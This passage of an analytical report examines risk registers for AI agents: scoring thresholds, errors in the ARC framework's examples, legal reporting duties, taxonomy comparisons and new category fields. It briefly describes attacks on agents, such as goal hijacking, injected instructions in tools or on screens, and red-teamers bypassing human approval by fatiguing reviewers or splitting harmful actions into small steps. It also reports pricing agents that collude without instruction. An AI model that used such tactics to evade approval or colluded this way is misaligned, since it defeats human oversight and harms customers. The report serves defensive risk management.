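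A team rates each applicable risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Khoo and colleagues describe the likelihood scale as running from "very likely to very rare", which could suggest that 1 means very likely. In their examples, however, 5 is the most likely, so a rating form should show the meaning beside each number.

The organisation then sets a minimum for each score. Only risks that reach both minimums count as "relevant" and require controls. A more cautious organisation can set lower minimums and so manage more risks.

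The paper's main example is Researcher, a hypothetical agent that clarifies a question, searches the web and writes a report. The company's minimums are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. The appendix marks these nine risks as relevant:

| Risk | Description | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISK-003 | The language model isn't capable or reliable enough | 4 | 4 |
| RISK-007 | Nobody checks or cleans the inputs to tools | 4 | 5 |
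| RISK-012 | One agent's error spreads to others | 4 | 4 |
| RISK-024 | Undesirable content | 4 | 4 |
| RISK-025 | Unqualified advice in specialised fields | 4 | 4 |
| RISK-026 | Controversial or sensitive content | 3 | 4 |
| RISK-028 | Invented or inaccurate content | 4 | 5 |
| RISK-034 | Prompt injection through malicious websites | 4 | 5 |
| RISK-035 | Unreliable information or websites | 4 | 5 |

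RISK-026 is exactly on the threshold. Khoo and colleagues say that risks "above" the threshold require controls, but they mark this one as relevant, so they must mean "at or above". If "above" meant strictly above, only the four risks with a likelihood of 5 would remain relevant.

Small changes to the threshold have uneven effects on the same ratings:

| Rule | Number of relevant risks | Change from the paper's rule |
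|---|---|---|
| Impact at least 3, likelihood at least 4 | 9 | None |
| Impact at least 3, likelihood at least 3 | 9 | None |
| Impact at least 3, likelihood at least 2 | 11 | Adds RISK-019 (plans that don't meet the user's needs) and RISK-029 (copyrighted content) |
| Impact at least 4, likelihood at least 4 | 8 | Drops RISK-026 |
| Impact at least 3, likelihood at least 5 | 4 | Keeps only RISK-007, RISK-028, RISK-034 and RISK-035 |

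Lowering the likelihood minimum from 4 to 3 doesn't change the list, but raising it from 4 to 5 removes more than half the risks. A company should try neighbouring thresholds before choosing one. If raising the minimum by one point removes five risks, the difference between "likely" and "very likely" needs to be defined by more than a number.

The website's own worked example, a fact-checking agent, uses a different rule. The team multiplies impact by likelihood and keeps any risk that scores more than 9. Six of the 35 ratings pass, and the same six would pass a rule requiring at least 3 on each scale. But the two rules can give different results. A risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 scores 10, so the team's rule would keep it even though its likelihood is below 3. If a risk is rated 3 on both scales, it meets both minimums, but the team's rule would drop it because it scores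 exactly 9.

Multiplication also gives an unlikely catastrophe (5 × 2) the same score as an almost certain minor nuisance (2 × 5), although the scales don't show that the two deserve equal attention. Neither rule catches a risk with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1. An organisation could require a senior person to review every risk with an impact of 5, however rare it seems.

### Recounting the Researcher example

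The paper's main text and appendix differ on which risks remain after the threshold. The main text lists ten: 003, 009, 017, 023, 034, 035, 036, 038, 053 and 054. The appendix lists nine, and only 003, 034 and 035 appear in both.

Of the other seven, the appendix rates RISK-009 and RISK-017 as not relevant. RISK-023, RISK-036 and RISK-038 concern choosing between tools, operating a computer's screen and using unfamiliar interfaces, none of which are among Researcher's listed capabilities. RISK-053 and RISK-054 are not in the register, which ends at RISK-046.

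The totals don't match either. According to the text, 38 risks apply to Researcher, but the appendix has only 28 rows. One row rates RISK-018 (missing records of an agent's decisions) a second time, and RISK-014 (runaway feedback loops between agents) has no rating. The text also lists 48 applicable risks for Vibe Coder, the paper's hypothetical app-building agent, which is more than the whole register contains. The printed register has 19 entries for Vibe Coder's capabilities, which makes 37 with the 18 baseline risks.

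Most of these discrepancies most likely arose because someone shortened and renumbered an older register without updating the examples. The text says that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. If that is exactly right, the totals of 48 and 38 mean that Researcher has ten capability risks, as it does in the printed register, and that both agents share 28 other risks. The printed register has only 18 others.

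The version published in the proceedings of a 2026 conference repeats the mistake. Khoo and colleagues keep the same ten numbers and the totals of 38 and 48, and refer readers to the website for the register. They also leave out the appendix with the ratings, so a reader who has only that version can't recount them.

### Controls attached to the wrong risks

A more serious problem is that *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (2025), a copy of the register by the company LatticeFlow AI, attaches many controls to the wrong risk from about RISK-012 onwards. For example, the only control listed for the risk of repeating personal information is a way to reduce invented facts. The control that removes personal information from answers is listed one entry earlier, under controversial content.

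The printed table in the preprint appears to have the same fault. LatticeFlow AI's copy lists filtering web content as a control for leaked payment credentials, but the preprint's main text recommends it for prompt injection through websites, which suggests that the table's pairing is a mistake.

A team that followed the copy for Researcher would respond to the risk of offensive content by declining requests for medical, financial and legal advice. The filter that detects offensive output is listed under RISK-023, incorrect tool selection, which doesn't apply to Researcher, so the team could complete every step without learning that it needed the filter.

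According to the paper's text, Researcher needs 17 controls, supposedly for its ten risks. In LatticeFlow AI's copy, the appendix's nine risks have 17 controls, while the eight of the text's ten risks that exist have 18. The figure of 17 therefore probably comes from the appendix's nine risks.

These mistakes are in illustrations and don't refute the method. But they are typical of what happens to a register after a few revisions, and an auditor can look for them directly:

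- Check that every risk number in an assessment exists in the register.
- Check that every applicable risk has exactly one rating.
- Recalculate the totals and the list of relevant risks from the individual ratings.
- Read each control beside its risk and ask whether it would help.
- Record which version of the register the team used.

A spreadsheet can do the first three checks, but somebody has to read the controls to do the fourth, because every misplaced control has a valid number and a sensible description.

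### Ratings that depend on hidden assumptions

A team should also check the appendix's explanations for consistency. Khoo and colleagues give poor alignment of the language model an impact of only 2, because a person views and verifies Researcher's reports. They give unqualified advice an impact of 4, because users are likely to trust the reports. Both could be true of different users, but a team can't dismiss one risk by assuming that users verify the reports and keep another by assuming that they don't. It should record one assumption about how carefully people check the agent's work and use it for every rating.

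Some ratings already take controls into account. Researcher's risk from untrusted language models has a likelihood of 1 because the agent uses models from trusted providers. That rating makes the risk irrelevant, so it is dropped along with its controls, including a Level 0 requirement to use only models from trusted developers. But meeting that requirement is what made the risk unlikely. Without it, the team's required controls would not prevent a later switch to a cheaper model from an unknown source.

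Organisations can prevent this by rating each risk before and after existing controls, and applying the threshold to the first rating. The second rating measures residual risk, which is what remains when the controls work as intended. Organisations should also require every Level 0 control that could apply to the agent, even where the risk falls below the threshold. It is unclear whether the paper requires this, but its count of 17 controls for Researcher suggests that it doesn't.

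Recording the later rating can lead to decisions that a list of technical controls wouldn't produce, such as where to deploy an agent. The fact checker's residual risks include malicious websites that get past the filters, false claims that spread from one step to the next, and poor sources that look authoritative. To address the last of these, the team plans small pilots in particular fields, with experts checking the agent's answers before wider use.

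### Where the hazard label helps

A hazard label is a poor guide to controls. At least four entries in the register could end in the exposure of private information, so all four would have the label "data", but each needs a different control:

| Risk | How the exposure happens | A control that fits |
|---|---|---|
| RISK-011 | The agent's memory carries information from one user or task to another | Limit the kinds of information the agent can store |
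| RISK-027 | The agent repeats personal information in its output | Detect and remove personal information from outputs |
| RISK-037 | The agent sees private information while operating a computer | Have a person take over when sensitive data is entered |
| RISK-043 | The agent reads private files or databases | Give it no access unless it strictly needs it |

The same is true of attacks. For example, filtering web content doesn't protect an agent that reads a spreadsheet containing a hidden instruction.

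The label is more useful for judging severity. Khoo and colleagues base impact on the field of work, the use of the agent, the sensitivity of its data and how critical the system is. They don't mention whether anyone can reverse the damage. IMDA includes the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors to consider, according to Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI*. Reversibility often depends on the hazard, since a leak is harder to undo than a deletion.

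A team could also replace the single impact score of 4 for prompt injection in the Researcher example with a separate rating for each hazard. Elsewhere in the appendix, Khoo and colleagues say the system contains no sensitive data, so an injection that leaked data might deserve a 2, while one that planted false claims in a report could still deserve a 4. The team would then know to spend more on checking sources than on preventing leaks, at least until users start entering confidential questions.

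Rating all 46 risks against nine hazards would require 414 pairs of scores, which is far too many. Separate ratings are worthwhile only when a risk passes the threshold and its hazards differ greatly in severity.

The label can also identify an owner if the organisation's teams match the categories. But different people are often responsible for responding to a leak and preventing one. For RISK-027, a privacy officer can assess the damage and contact the people affected, but an engineer has to build the filter. A register should therefore have separate fields for the owner of the hazard and the owner of each control. An entry with "all" in its hazard field has no natural hazard owner, so it should go to whoever runs the capability, such as web search.

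### Labels that can trigger a legal report

Some hazards come with legal deadlines, which a risk register can list so that staff know them before an incident. Two European Union laws show how much a label can help.

Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. It requires the organisation responsible for personal data to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the limit to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which rule is in force.

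A breach under the GDPR includes the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as well as its disclosure. An agent that deletes customer records could therefore trigger a duty to report even if nobody outside the company saw them. A leak of source code containing no personal data would get the ARC label "data", but the company would not have to report it under Article 33.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that only uses the system must tell the provider immediately.

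According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so companies can plan around these dates, but they should ask a lawyer whether any reporting duty applies to them sooner.

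| ARC label | Possible duty | What staff still need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data | GDPR, Article 33 | Is the data personal, and are people at risk? |
| Infrastructure and network | AI Act, Article 73 | Is the infrastructure critical, and is the disruption serious and irreversible? |
| Compromised user safety | AI Act, Article 73 | Did anyone die or suffer serious harm to their health? |
| Discriminatory or hateful content | AI Act, Article 73 | Did the incident break EU rules that protect fundamental rights? |

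For the three rows under the AI Act, staff also need to know whether the system is high-risk. Article 73 also covers serious harm to property and the environment, which no ARC label describes.

A company that looks only at a case's primary label could miss a legal duty. For example, it might file the Muse agent's disclosure of a seller's home address under user safety, but the disclosure could also be a personal data breach under European law. Staff should therefore check the legal duties for every label on a case, including labels still marked "possible".

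The deadlines also run from when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, which may be weeks before investigators agree on a cause. Both laws allow an organisation to send an incomplete report first and add details later. A register entry should name the person who decides whether to report and give the time limit, so nobody has to look them up with 72 hours left.

### ARCvisor and the evidence so far

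Khoo and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that the framework has had "no empirical evaluation yet". The nearest thing to one is a small trial of software that applies it. *ARCvisor*, by Foo, Khoo and Lee, describes this software, an open-source web tool that turns a description of an agent into a draft risk assessment.

The user fills in a form or provides a link to the agent's public code. A language model writes a description of the system, and a second model suggests which capabilities the system has. The tool looks up the corresponding risks in a machine-readable register, and a more capable model rates each one for impact and likelihood and explains its scores. The user sets the thresholds, marks which controls are in place or planned, describes the residual risks and exports a report. People are supposed to check and correct the models' work at each stage.

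Keeping the register in one set of files should prevent some of the mistakes in the Researcher example, because a new assessment always uses the current numbers. Someone could still attach a control to the wrong risk, and the tool would then repeat that mistake in every assessment.

Foo and colleagues tested the tool on real agents that their organisation was considering, with staff from governance and engineering teams. In a survey afterwards, participants gave it an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them said that it cut assessment time by more than half. One reported that the tool had missed a capability of his system.

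The results suggest that people who do these assessments find the tool convenient, but are much weaker evidence that the assessments are good. The participants worked for the organisation that built the tool and gave their own estimates of the time saved, and Foo and colleagues don't say how many there were. Participants reported whether the tool had found all the "intuitively obvious" risks, so the survey couldn't show whether it found the less obvious ones, which are the main reason to use a register. Foo and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and limited validation.

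The missed capability deserves more attention than the average scores, because in ARC an agent's capabilities determine which risks a team sees. If the tool failed to detect that an agent could make payments, the assessment would omit both risks about business transactions, and a reviewer would not see even a low rating to question. A reviewer should therefore compare the list of capabilities with the agent's actual permissions before reading the scores.

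For a stronger test, the organisation could have several teams, some with the tool and some without, assess the same agents, and ask outside experts to list the risks independently. It could then count how many of the experts' risks each team found and check whether the teams chose the same controls. Once the agents had been in use for a while, it could also check how many of their incidents matched an entry the team had rated as relevant.

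## Finding what the categories miss and revising them

A team can rate every entry in its register and still overlook a harm that none of its categories describes. Analysts tend to put such a harm in the nearest category, so the totals don't show the gap. An "other" category, which the ARC table lacks, helps if analysts using it write a sentence about the harm they couldn't place. But it only records harms that somebody has already noticed. To find more, a team can try to sort risks from an existing list into its categories, map those categories onto another scheme, and compare them with what tests and incidents have shown.

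### Placing known risks

The ARC register is a good first test because Khoo and colleagues support each of its 46 risks with a real example or an academic study. The printed register lists no hazards, so the last two columns of this table are this report's interpretation, and Khoo and colleagues might place the three risks differently.

| Risk | Consequences in the register | Nearest ARC category | What the category leaves out |
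|---|---|---|---|
| RISK-029, copyrighted content | Infringement, legal liability, broken licence terms | Illegal activities | Infringement that isn't a crime |
| RISK-032, unauthorised business transactions | Financial loss, binding contracts, commitments nobody approved | Identity and access management | The money and the contract |
| RISK-018, missing decision traces | Operators can't reconstruct failures or audit them properly | None | Everything, because nothing has been harmed yet |

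Suppose an agent puts a photographer's picture in an advertisement without a licence. The photographer loses a fee and may sue. The crime category is the closest match, but copyright infringement is often a civil matter, so the label would be too severe for many cases. Four of the register's 46 descriptions name legal trouble as a consequence, but none of the nine hazard categories mentions legal liability.

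An agent that signs a £50,000 contract when its limit is £10,000 has exceeded its authority, so the case could go under identity. The identity team could correct the agent's permissions, but it couldn't get the company out of the contract. Like the copyright case, this one suggests the table needs a place for legal and financial loss.

The entry for missing decision traces should stay, because missing records make almost every other failure harder to repair. But missing traces don't harm anyone by themselves, so the entry doesn't meet the requirement, read strictly, that every risk end in a hazard. A separate field for weakened safeguards would keep the entry without describing it as a harm.

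The requirement also limits what a team can learn from this exercise. If every entry in the register is supposed to lead to one of the nine hazards, most entries should fit. The team will probably learn more by sorting cases collected for another purpose, such as customer complaints or insurance claims.

### Mapping one scheme onto another

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper from the AI Security Lab of the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guardrail the lab developed to screen users' requests to an agent and the agent's responses. The lab sorted the dangers it wanted to detect into 185 variants under seven broad domains. The paper includes a crosswalk, a table that matches entries in this taxonomy with those in three OWASP lists.

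| OWASP list | Items covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

How complete the taxonomy looks depends on which list it is compared with. It covers 80% of the list about language-model applications in general, but 47% of one of the two lists about agents. The agent lists include more problems that a guardrail of this kind can't detect.

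The guardrail reads one request or one response at a time, so the lab left out dangers that people can detect only from a longer conversation, a record of the agent's steps or monitoring of the whole system. The OWASP items without a match include failures that spread between agents, weaknesses in audit logs or supply chains, and false information that the model generates. These omissions are reasonable for a filter designed to decide in about 50 milliseconds, but they would be serious gaps in a company's incident register, which has to record damage whether or not a filter could have prevented it.

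Mapping in the other direction reveals different gaps. On an outside reading, five of ARC's nine categories have at least a partial counterpart in the lab's taxonomy: the four security categories and crime, which the taxonomy covers through malware and cyberattacks. Discrimination, inappropriate content, user safety and misrepresentation have no direct counterpart. The lab excludes subjects such as pornography and violence because it thinks they concern what a model says rather than what an agent does. That reason doesn't explain the absence of biased decisions, since rejecting a job applicant is an action. A more likely explanation is that nobody can detect a pattern of bias from a single rejection.

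Vague categories also raise coverage percentages. A scheme with one category called "harm" would cover 100% of any list but be useless. A team making its own crosswalk should mark each match as full or partial and record the unmatched entries on both sides.

Two schemes can also miss the same hazards. The Ant Group lab built its taxonomy from a survey of industry frameworks, and the ones it cites are the three OWASP documents it later checked the taxonomy against. The comparison could show which hazards in those documents the taxonomy had left out, but it was unlikely to reveal any that OWASP had overlooked.

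Sometimes an entry has no match because the schemes sort different things. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for auditing AI systems, has a category for agentic AI. It finds few matches for this category in other frameworks, except for some published in 2025 and 2026, and treats this as a gap in governance. That may be true of audits that cover every kind of AI. But one of its examples is an agent with deletion access that reads too much into an instruction, which ARC would class as a data hazard. In a register that covers only agents, every entry would belong under "agentic AI", so the category would not help sort them.

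Companies may need crosswalks between category schemes even if they are happy with their own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) describes banks, vendors, independent assessors and regulators using different vocabularies for agents, and governance and security tools using different data formats. A bank with agents from three suppliers could receive incident reports under three schemes. It could safely add up incidents in the categories that match fully, but it would have to read the individual reports in the others.

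### Comparing the categories with experience

Microsoft has published one revision of its taxonomy of agent failures, with additions from a year of testing. For the April 2025 version, Microsoft catalogued failures from attacks on its own agents, asked teams across the company to review the list, and interviewed outside practitioners. That version separated security from safety and marked each failure mode as new to agents or already known from other AI systems.

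In June 2026, Microsoft added seven failure modes. Several involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools.

| Added failure mode | What happens | Why Microsoft added it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside tool or template contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Agents now read tool descriptions from third-party registries |
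| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task steer the agent towards another goal | The first version didn't separate this clearly from taking over the agent |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and a coordinating agent believes it | Agents now pass tasks along chains |
| Visual attack on computer use | Text or images on a screen carry instructions that people don't notice | Agents that operate screens are now in ordinary use |
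| Session context contamination | An attacker plants information early in a session that biases later steps | Testers found it highly effective and hard to detect |
| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools | The first version came before these connections were standardised |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | Testers often needed this information for their most damaging attacks |

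Microsoft says that a year of operational data justified all seven additions, but its summary of the testers' findings mentions only two of them, session context contamination and capability disclosure. For most of the others, Microsoft cites new technology or a distinction the first version had blurred. It also cites operational experience for attacks on agents that use screens.

The failures that testers exploited most often were already in the first version. Microsoft reports that testers bypassed human approval at "very high frequency", and that prompt injection through outside content and memory poisoning were also frequent. The year of testing was therefore at least as useful for showing which existing categories mattered as for finding missing ones. Microsoft's announcement gives these frequencies only in words, so other companies can't compare their own results with them.

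All seven additions describe somebody attacking an agent or extracting information from it, which is what red teams are hired to do. Red teams are much less likely to discover that an agent deletes the wrong records during routine use, so a company also needs reports from staff and customers. Public databases won't replace those reports. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Australia's AI Safety Institute and the Gradient Institute, notes that such databases mostly capture dramatic failures that have become public, while companies find subtler ones internally and rarely share them.

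None of Microsoft's additions requires a new hazard category in ARC. If hidden text on a screen makes an agent send out a customer file, the result is still a data breach. The company should add the attack to its register and test for it, but not change the hazard table. Otherwise the table will grow with every new kind of attack, and its categories will overlap more. Two of Microsoft's additions already overlap, since a poisoned tool description on an MCP server is both a supply chain compromise and an abuse of MCP.

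### Ways to fill a gap

A team that finds a gap can add a category, widen a definition, or add another field that applies to every case. A new category makes sense when the damage is of a different kind and someone else needs to handle it. A wider definition is better when a familiar kind of damage affects someone or something the old wording left out. If the missing detail could apply to almost any category, it belongs in a separate field.

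*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies research on agent security along six dimensions, including the type of failure, the stage of development and the strength of the evidence. Its review of 50 papers found 11 on attacks and 12 on defences, but only three audits and two papers on operations. A company could look for similar gaps by counting its own entries along each dimension. It probably shouldn't copy all six, because reviewers code a paper once and at leisure, while an incident team has to fill in its form during or just after an emergency.

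### Harm between agents with different owners

Some failures arise from how agents interact, even when each one does what its owner asked. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a coffee order with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer expects 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier prepares 18 crates for 3 July. Both agents have the same record, and neither organisation can see the misunderstanding in its own system.

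Reid and colleagues group these interactions by how much common governance the agents have:

- **Singular governance.** One organisation controls all the agents and can change any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, as in a marketplace, and each controls only its own.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet unknown agents on public infrastructure, with no central authority.

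The group a problem falls into determines who can fix it. A company can correct the date format in its own agents, but it needs an agreement with its suppliers to set a common format for the whole market.

In some cases, the harm falls on people who have no agent at all. IMDA's pricing agents, for example, raise prices together without any instruction to collude. Reid and colleagues cite evidence of this from older software. In a study of German petrol stations, margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted algorithmic pricing, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Reid and colleagues also describe simulations in which language models shared a fishery or a pasture. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, even though they could have sustained it.

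Adding a field with the three levels of governance is better than creating a category for "multi-agent harm" or widening an existing one. The field leaves the hazard categories unchanged and shows whether the company can repair the problem alone. A new category would group the coffee order, the petrol prices and the empty fishery, which have a similar setting but different damage and remedies. Widening an existing category wouldn't work well either, because an interaction between agents can also cause a leak, an outage or an injury.

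For now, the field may have the same value in nearly every case. In consultations with Australian and other industry representatives, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents to each other on purpose. But a customer can use a personal agent to contact a company's service agent, so agents with different owners may already be interacting without the company having planned for it.

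Impact ratings can also understate the harm from price collusion. The companies that own the pricing agents make more money, so a risk manager who considers only the effect on their own company would rate the impact as minimal. The register needs a separate rating for harm to outsiders, because otherwise a profitable harm could fall below the threshold however many customers it affects.

### Loss of human oversight

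UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile of standards for managing the risks of AI agents in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The profile treats loss of control as a separate, high-priority category, according to *The loss of control problem*, a blog post by the vendor Speeki. ARC has no such category, although several of its risks involve poor monitoring.

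People can lose oversight gradually, even if no agent resists them. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute to check each request for approval, which allows 480 checks in an eight-hour day. If ten agents each send 100 requests a day, the reviewer has less than 29 seconds for each and can't check them all properly, even though the approval step is still in place.

Attackers can also bypass human approval. Microsoft's testers wore reviewers down with repeated requests, exploited systems that asked for approval only some of the time, and split harmful actions into steps that each looked too minor to review. In several tests, an outside input led to serious results such as data theft with no human involvement after someone started the agent.

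There are good arguments for making loss of oversight a hazard category. If an agent runs for a weekend while nobody can see or stop it, the company should take that seriously even if nothing else goes wrong. ARC already includes one dangerous state, an intruder's extra permissions, that may cause no further damage. An agent that nobody can stop would also clearly be a hazard in the engineers' sense of the word.

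The main argument against a new category for oversight failures is that oversight usually fails together with something else, as when a reviewer approves a bad payment or a missing alert lets a leak continue. Analysts would have to attach the oversight label to a large share of cases, where it would compete with the labels that describe the damage. Chen and colleagues avoid this by listing "governance failure" among the ways a system can fail. Their term includes missing incident response and weak means of withdrawing permissions.

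It seems best to start with a safeguard field that records whether approval, monitoring, logging or the means of stopping the agent failed. Missing decision traces would go there too. If the field showed repeated cases in which people lost the ability to see or stop an agent and no other damage occurred, the company could later add a hazard category for them. That category should be the primary label only in those cases, as with the existing rule for identity.

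### Money, property and other people

Financial loss is the strongest candidate for a new category. ARC covers fraud and agents that exceed their permissions, but it has no category for an honest mistake that costs someone £40,000. Widening user safety to include financial loss would group overcharged customers with injured ones, and the same team is unlikely to be right for both.

Reid and colleagues describe an example that would test the new category. A procurement agent has permission to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, its owner notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company now has a contract it didn't want and may need the marketplace's dispute process to get out of it, even though there was no attacker, no leak and nothing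 wrong with the servers.

The category needs a limit because nearly every incident costs someone money. It could cover cases where an agent's action directly causes someone to lose money, goods, property or a legal right, and exclude the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The server contract and the photographer's picture would both qualify, the picture because the photographer has a right to decide who uses it and on what terms. The PocketOS deletion would stay under data. False pension advice would move from misrepresentation to the new category if a customer lost money by following it.

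Damage to physical property can go in the same category, at least at first. If an agent that manages a building turns off the heating in January and a pipe bursts, the owner has lost property, much as if the agent had spent the owner's money. A company whose agents control machinery will probably want a separate category for physical damage, because engineers need to investigate it. Microsoft expects more failures of this kind as agents start to interact with the physical world.

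Environmental damage fits the categories less well. If an agent releases polluted water into a river that nobody owns, there may be no customer or insurer to report a loss. For an office assistant, a yes-or-no field for environmental damage is enough, and it would alert lawyers to a possible reporting duty under the EU's AI Act. An organisation that runs a water system or a power station should have a full category for it.

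Harm to third parties doesn't need its own category, because it can take any form. The victim field and the change from "user safety" to "personal safety" already cover it. A "third-party harm" category would also draw attention away from the kind of damage, since it would group a bystander with a broken leg with a supplier with an unpaid invoice, even though they need different help.

### Small errors that add up

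All the schemes so far work best when something identifiable happens. Chen and colleagues include "side-effect amplification", a type of failure that may not look like an event, in which an agent repeats harmless actions until together they do harm.

Suppose an agent updates 2,000 different customer records a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong. Nobody would call two errors a day an incident, but if they aren't corrected, the company will have 60 wrong records after 30 days and 730 after a year.

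Checking a random sample could reveal the problem, but probably not early. If the database has 100,000 records and a fraction *p* of them is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of *n* is approximately 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a sample of 300, the chance is about 16% after 30 days and 89% after a year. A team that checks once in the first month and finds no errors therefore has little evidence that the records are correct.

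A second agent may not catch many of the first one's errors. Reid and colleagues describe a study of a system in which one agent made a plan, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Agents that use the same model may also miss the same errors.

Errors that accumulate slowly fit the existing hazard categories, since wrong records are still a data problem. But the scheme needs a field for whether the harm was sudden or gradual, and a rule for when a series of errors becomes an incident. One possible rule is to count the series as an incident once its total is large enough that it would have qualified if it had all happened in one day. If the company treats 500 corrupted records in a day as an incident, the agent in this example would reach that total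 after 250 days.

The record should give the dates of the first and last known errors as well as the date of discovery. The company can then count the case once, in the year of discovery, without suggesting that all the damage happened then.

### Adding, merging and retiring categories

Khoo and colleagues recommend reviewing the register's risks and controls on a regular schedule, and a team could review the categories at the same meeting. Some changes should prompt a review sooner. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* points out that an agent's risks can change when it gets a new model, more tools or different credentials, or when its surroundings change. A team that gives an agent access to payments should check that same week whether the register has a category for financial loss.

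A company might consider adding a category after three cases filed under "other" that caused similar damage, or after one severe case. It should first ask whether the new category would change who responds, which controls they use or which legal duties apply. If it would change none of these, widening an existing definition or adding another field is enough. Two analysts should then test the proposed definition on new cases, as they would any other sorting rule.

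When a company merges two categories that analysts keep confusing, it must count incidents again instead of adding the old label totals. If 12 incidents have the application label, 9 have the infrastructure label and 4 of these have both, the merged category has 12 + 9 − 4 = 17 incidents, not 21.

A lack of cases is a poor reason to remove a category. If none of a company's 60 incidents involved dangerous materials, the true share of such incidents could still plausibly be as high as 5%, and a single one could be catastrophic. Removing a category is safer when the agents can no longer cause that kind of harm or when another category fully covers it. Reviews need to consider removals explicitly. Microsoft reported that a year of testing had disproved some of its earlier predictions, but it announced seven additions and no removals.

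A retired category should keep its name and number in old records, and no new category should reuse its number. Each record should also include the version of the scheme the analyst used. Otherwise someone reading it two years later won't know whether "user safety" included bystanders.

New categories can make old trends misleading. To prevent this, a company can sort one year's incidents under both the old and new categories. In this invented example, a company had 60 incidents in 2026 and then added a category for financial and property loss. The rows show the old primary labels, and the columns show the new ones.

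| Old label | Data | Identity | Misrepresentation | Financial and property loss | Old total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 28 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 30 |
| Identity | 0 | 11 | 0 | 7 | 18 |
| Misrepresentation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| New total | 28 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 60 |

Suppose the company records 11 identity incidents in 2027. Under the new definitions, the earlier year's total was also 11, but a manager who compares the 2027 figure with the old total of 18 will see a 39% fall and may credit the identity team for it.

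The company could use the same table to estimate earlier years. If it had 20 identity incidents in 2025, about 20 × 11/18, or 12, would probably keep that label under the new scheme. This assumes that 2025 had a similar mix of cases, which may be wrong, so the chart should mark the figure as an estimate. Sorting the old cases again is more reliable, but it is possible only if the records include what the agent did and who was harmed as well as the label.
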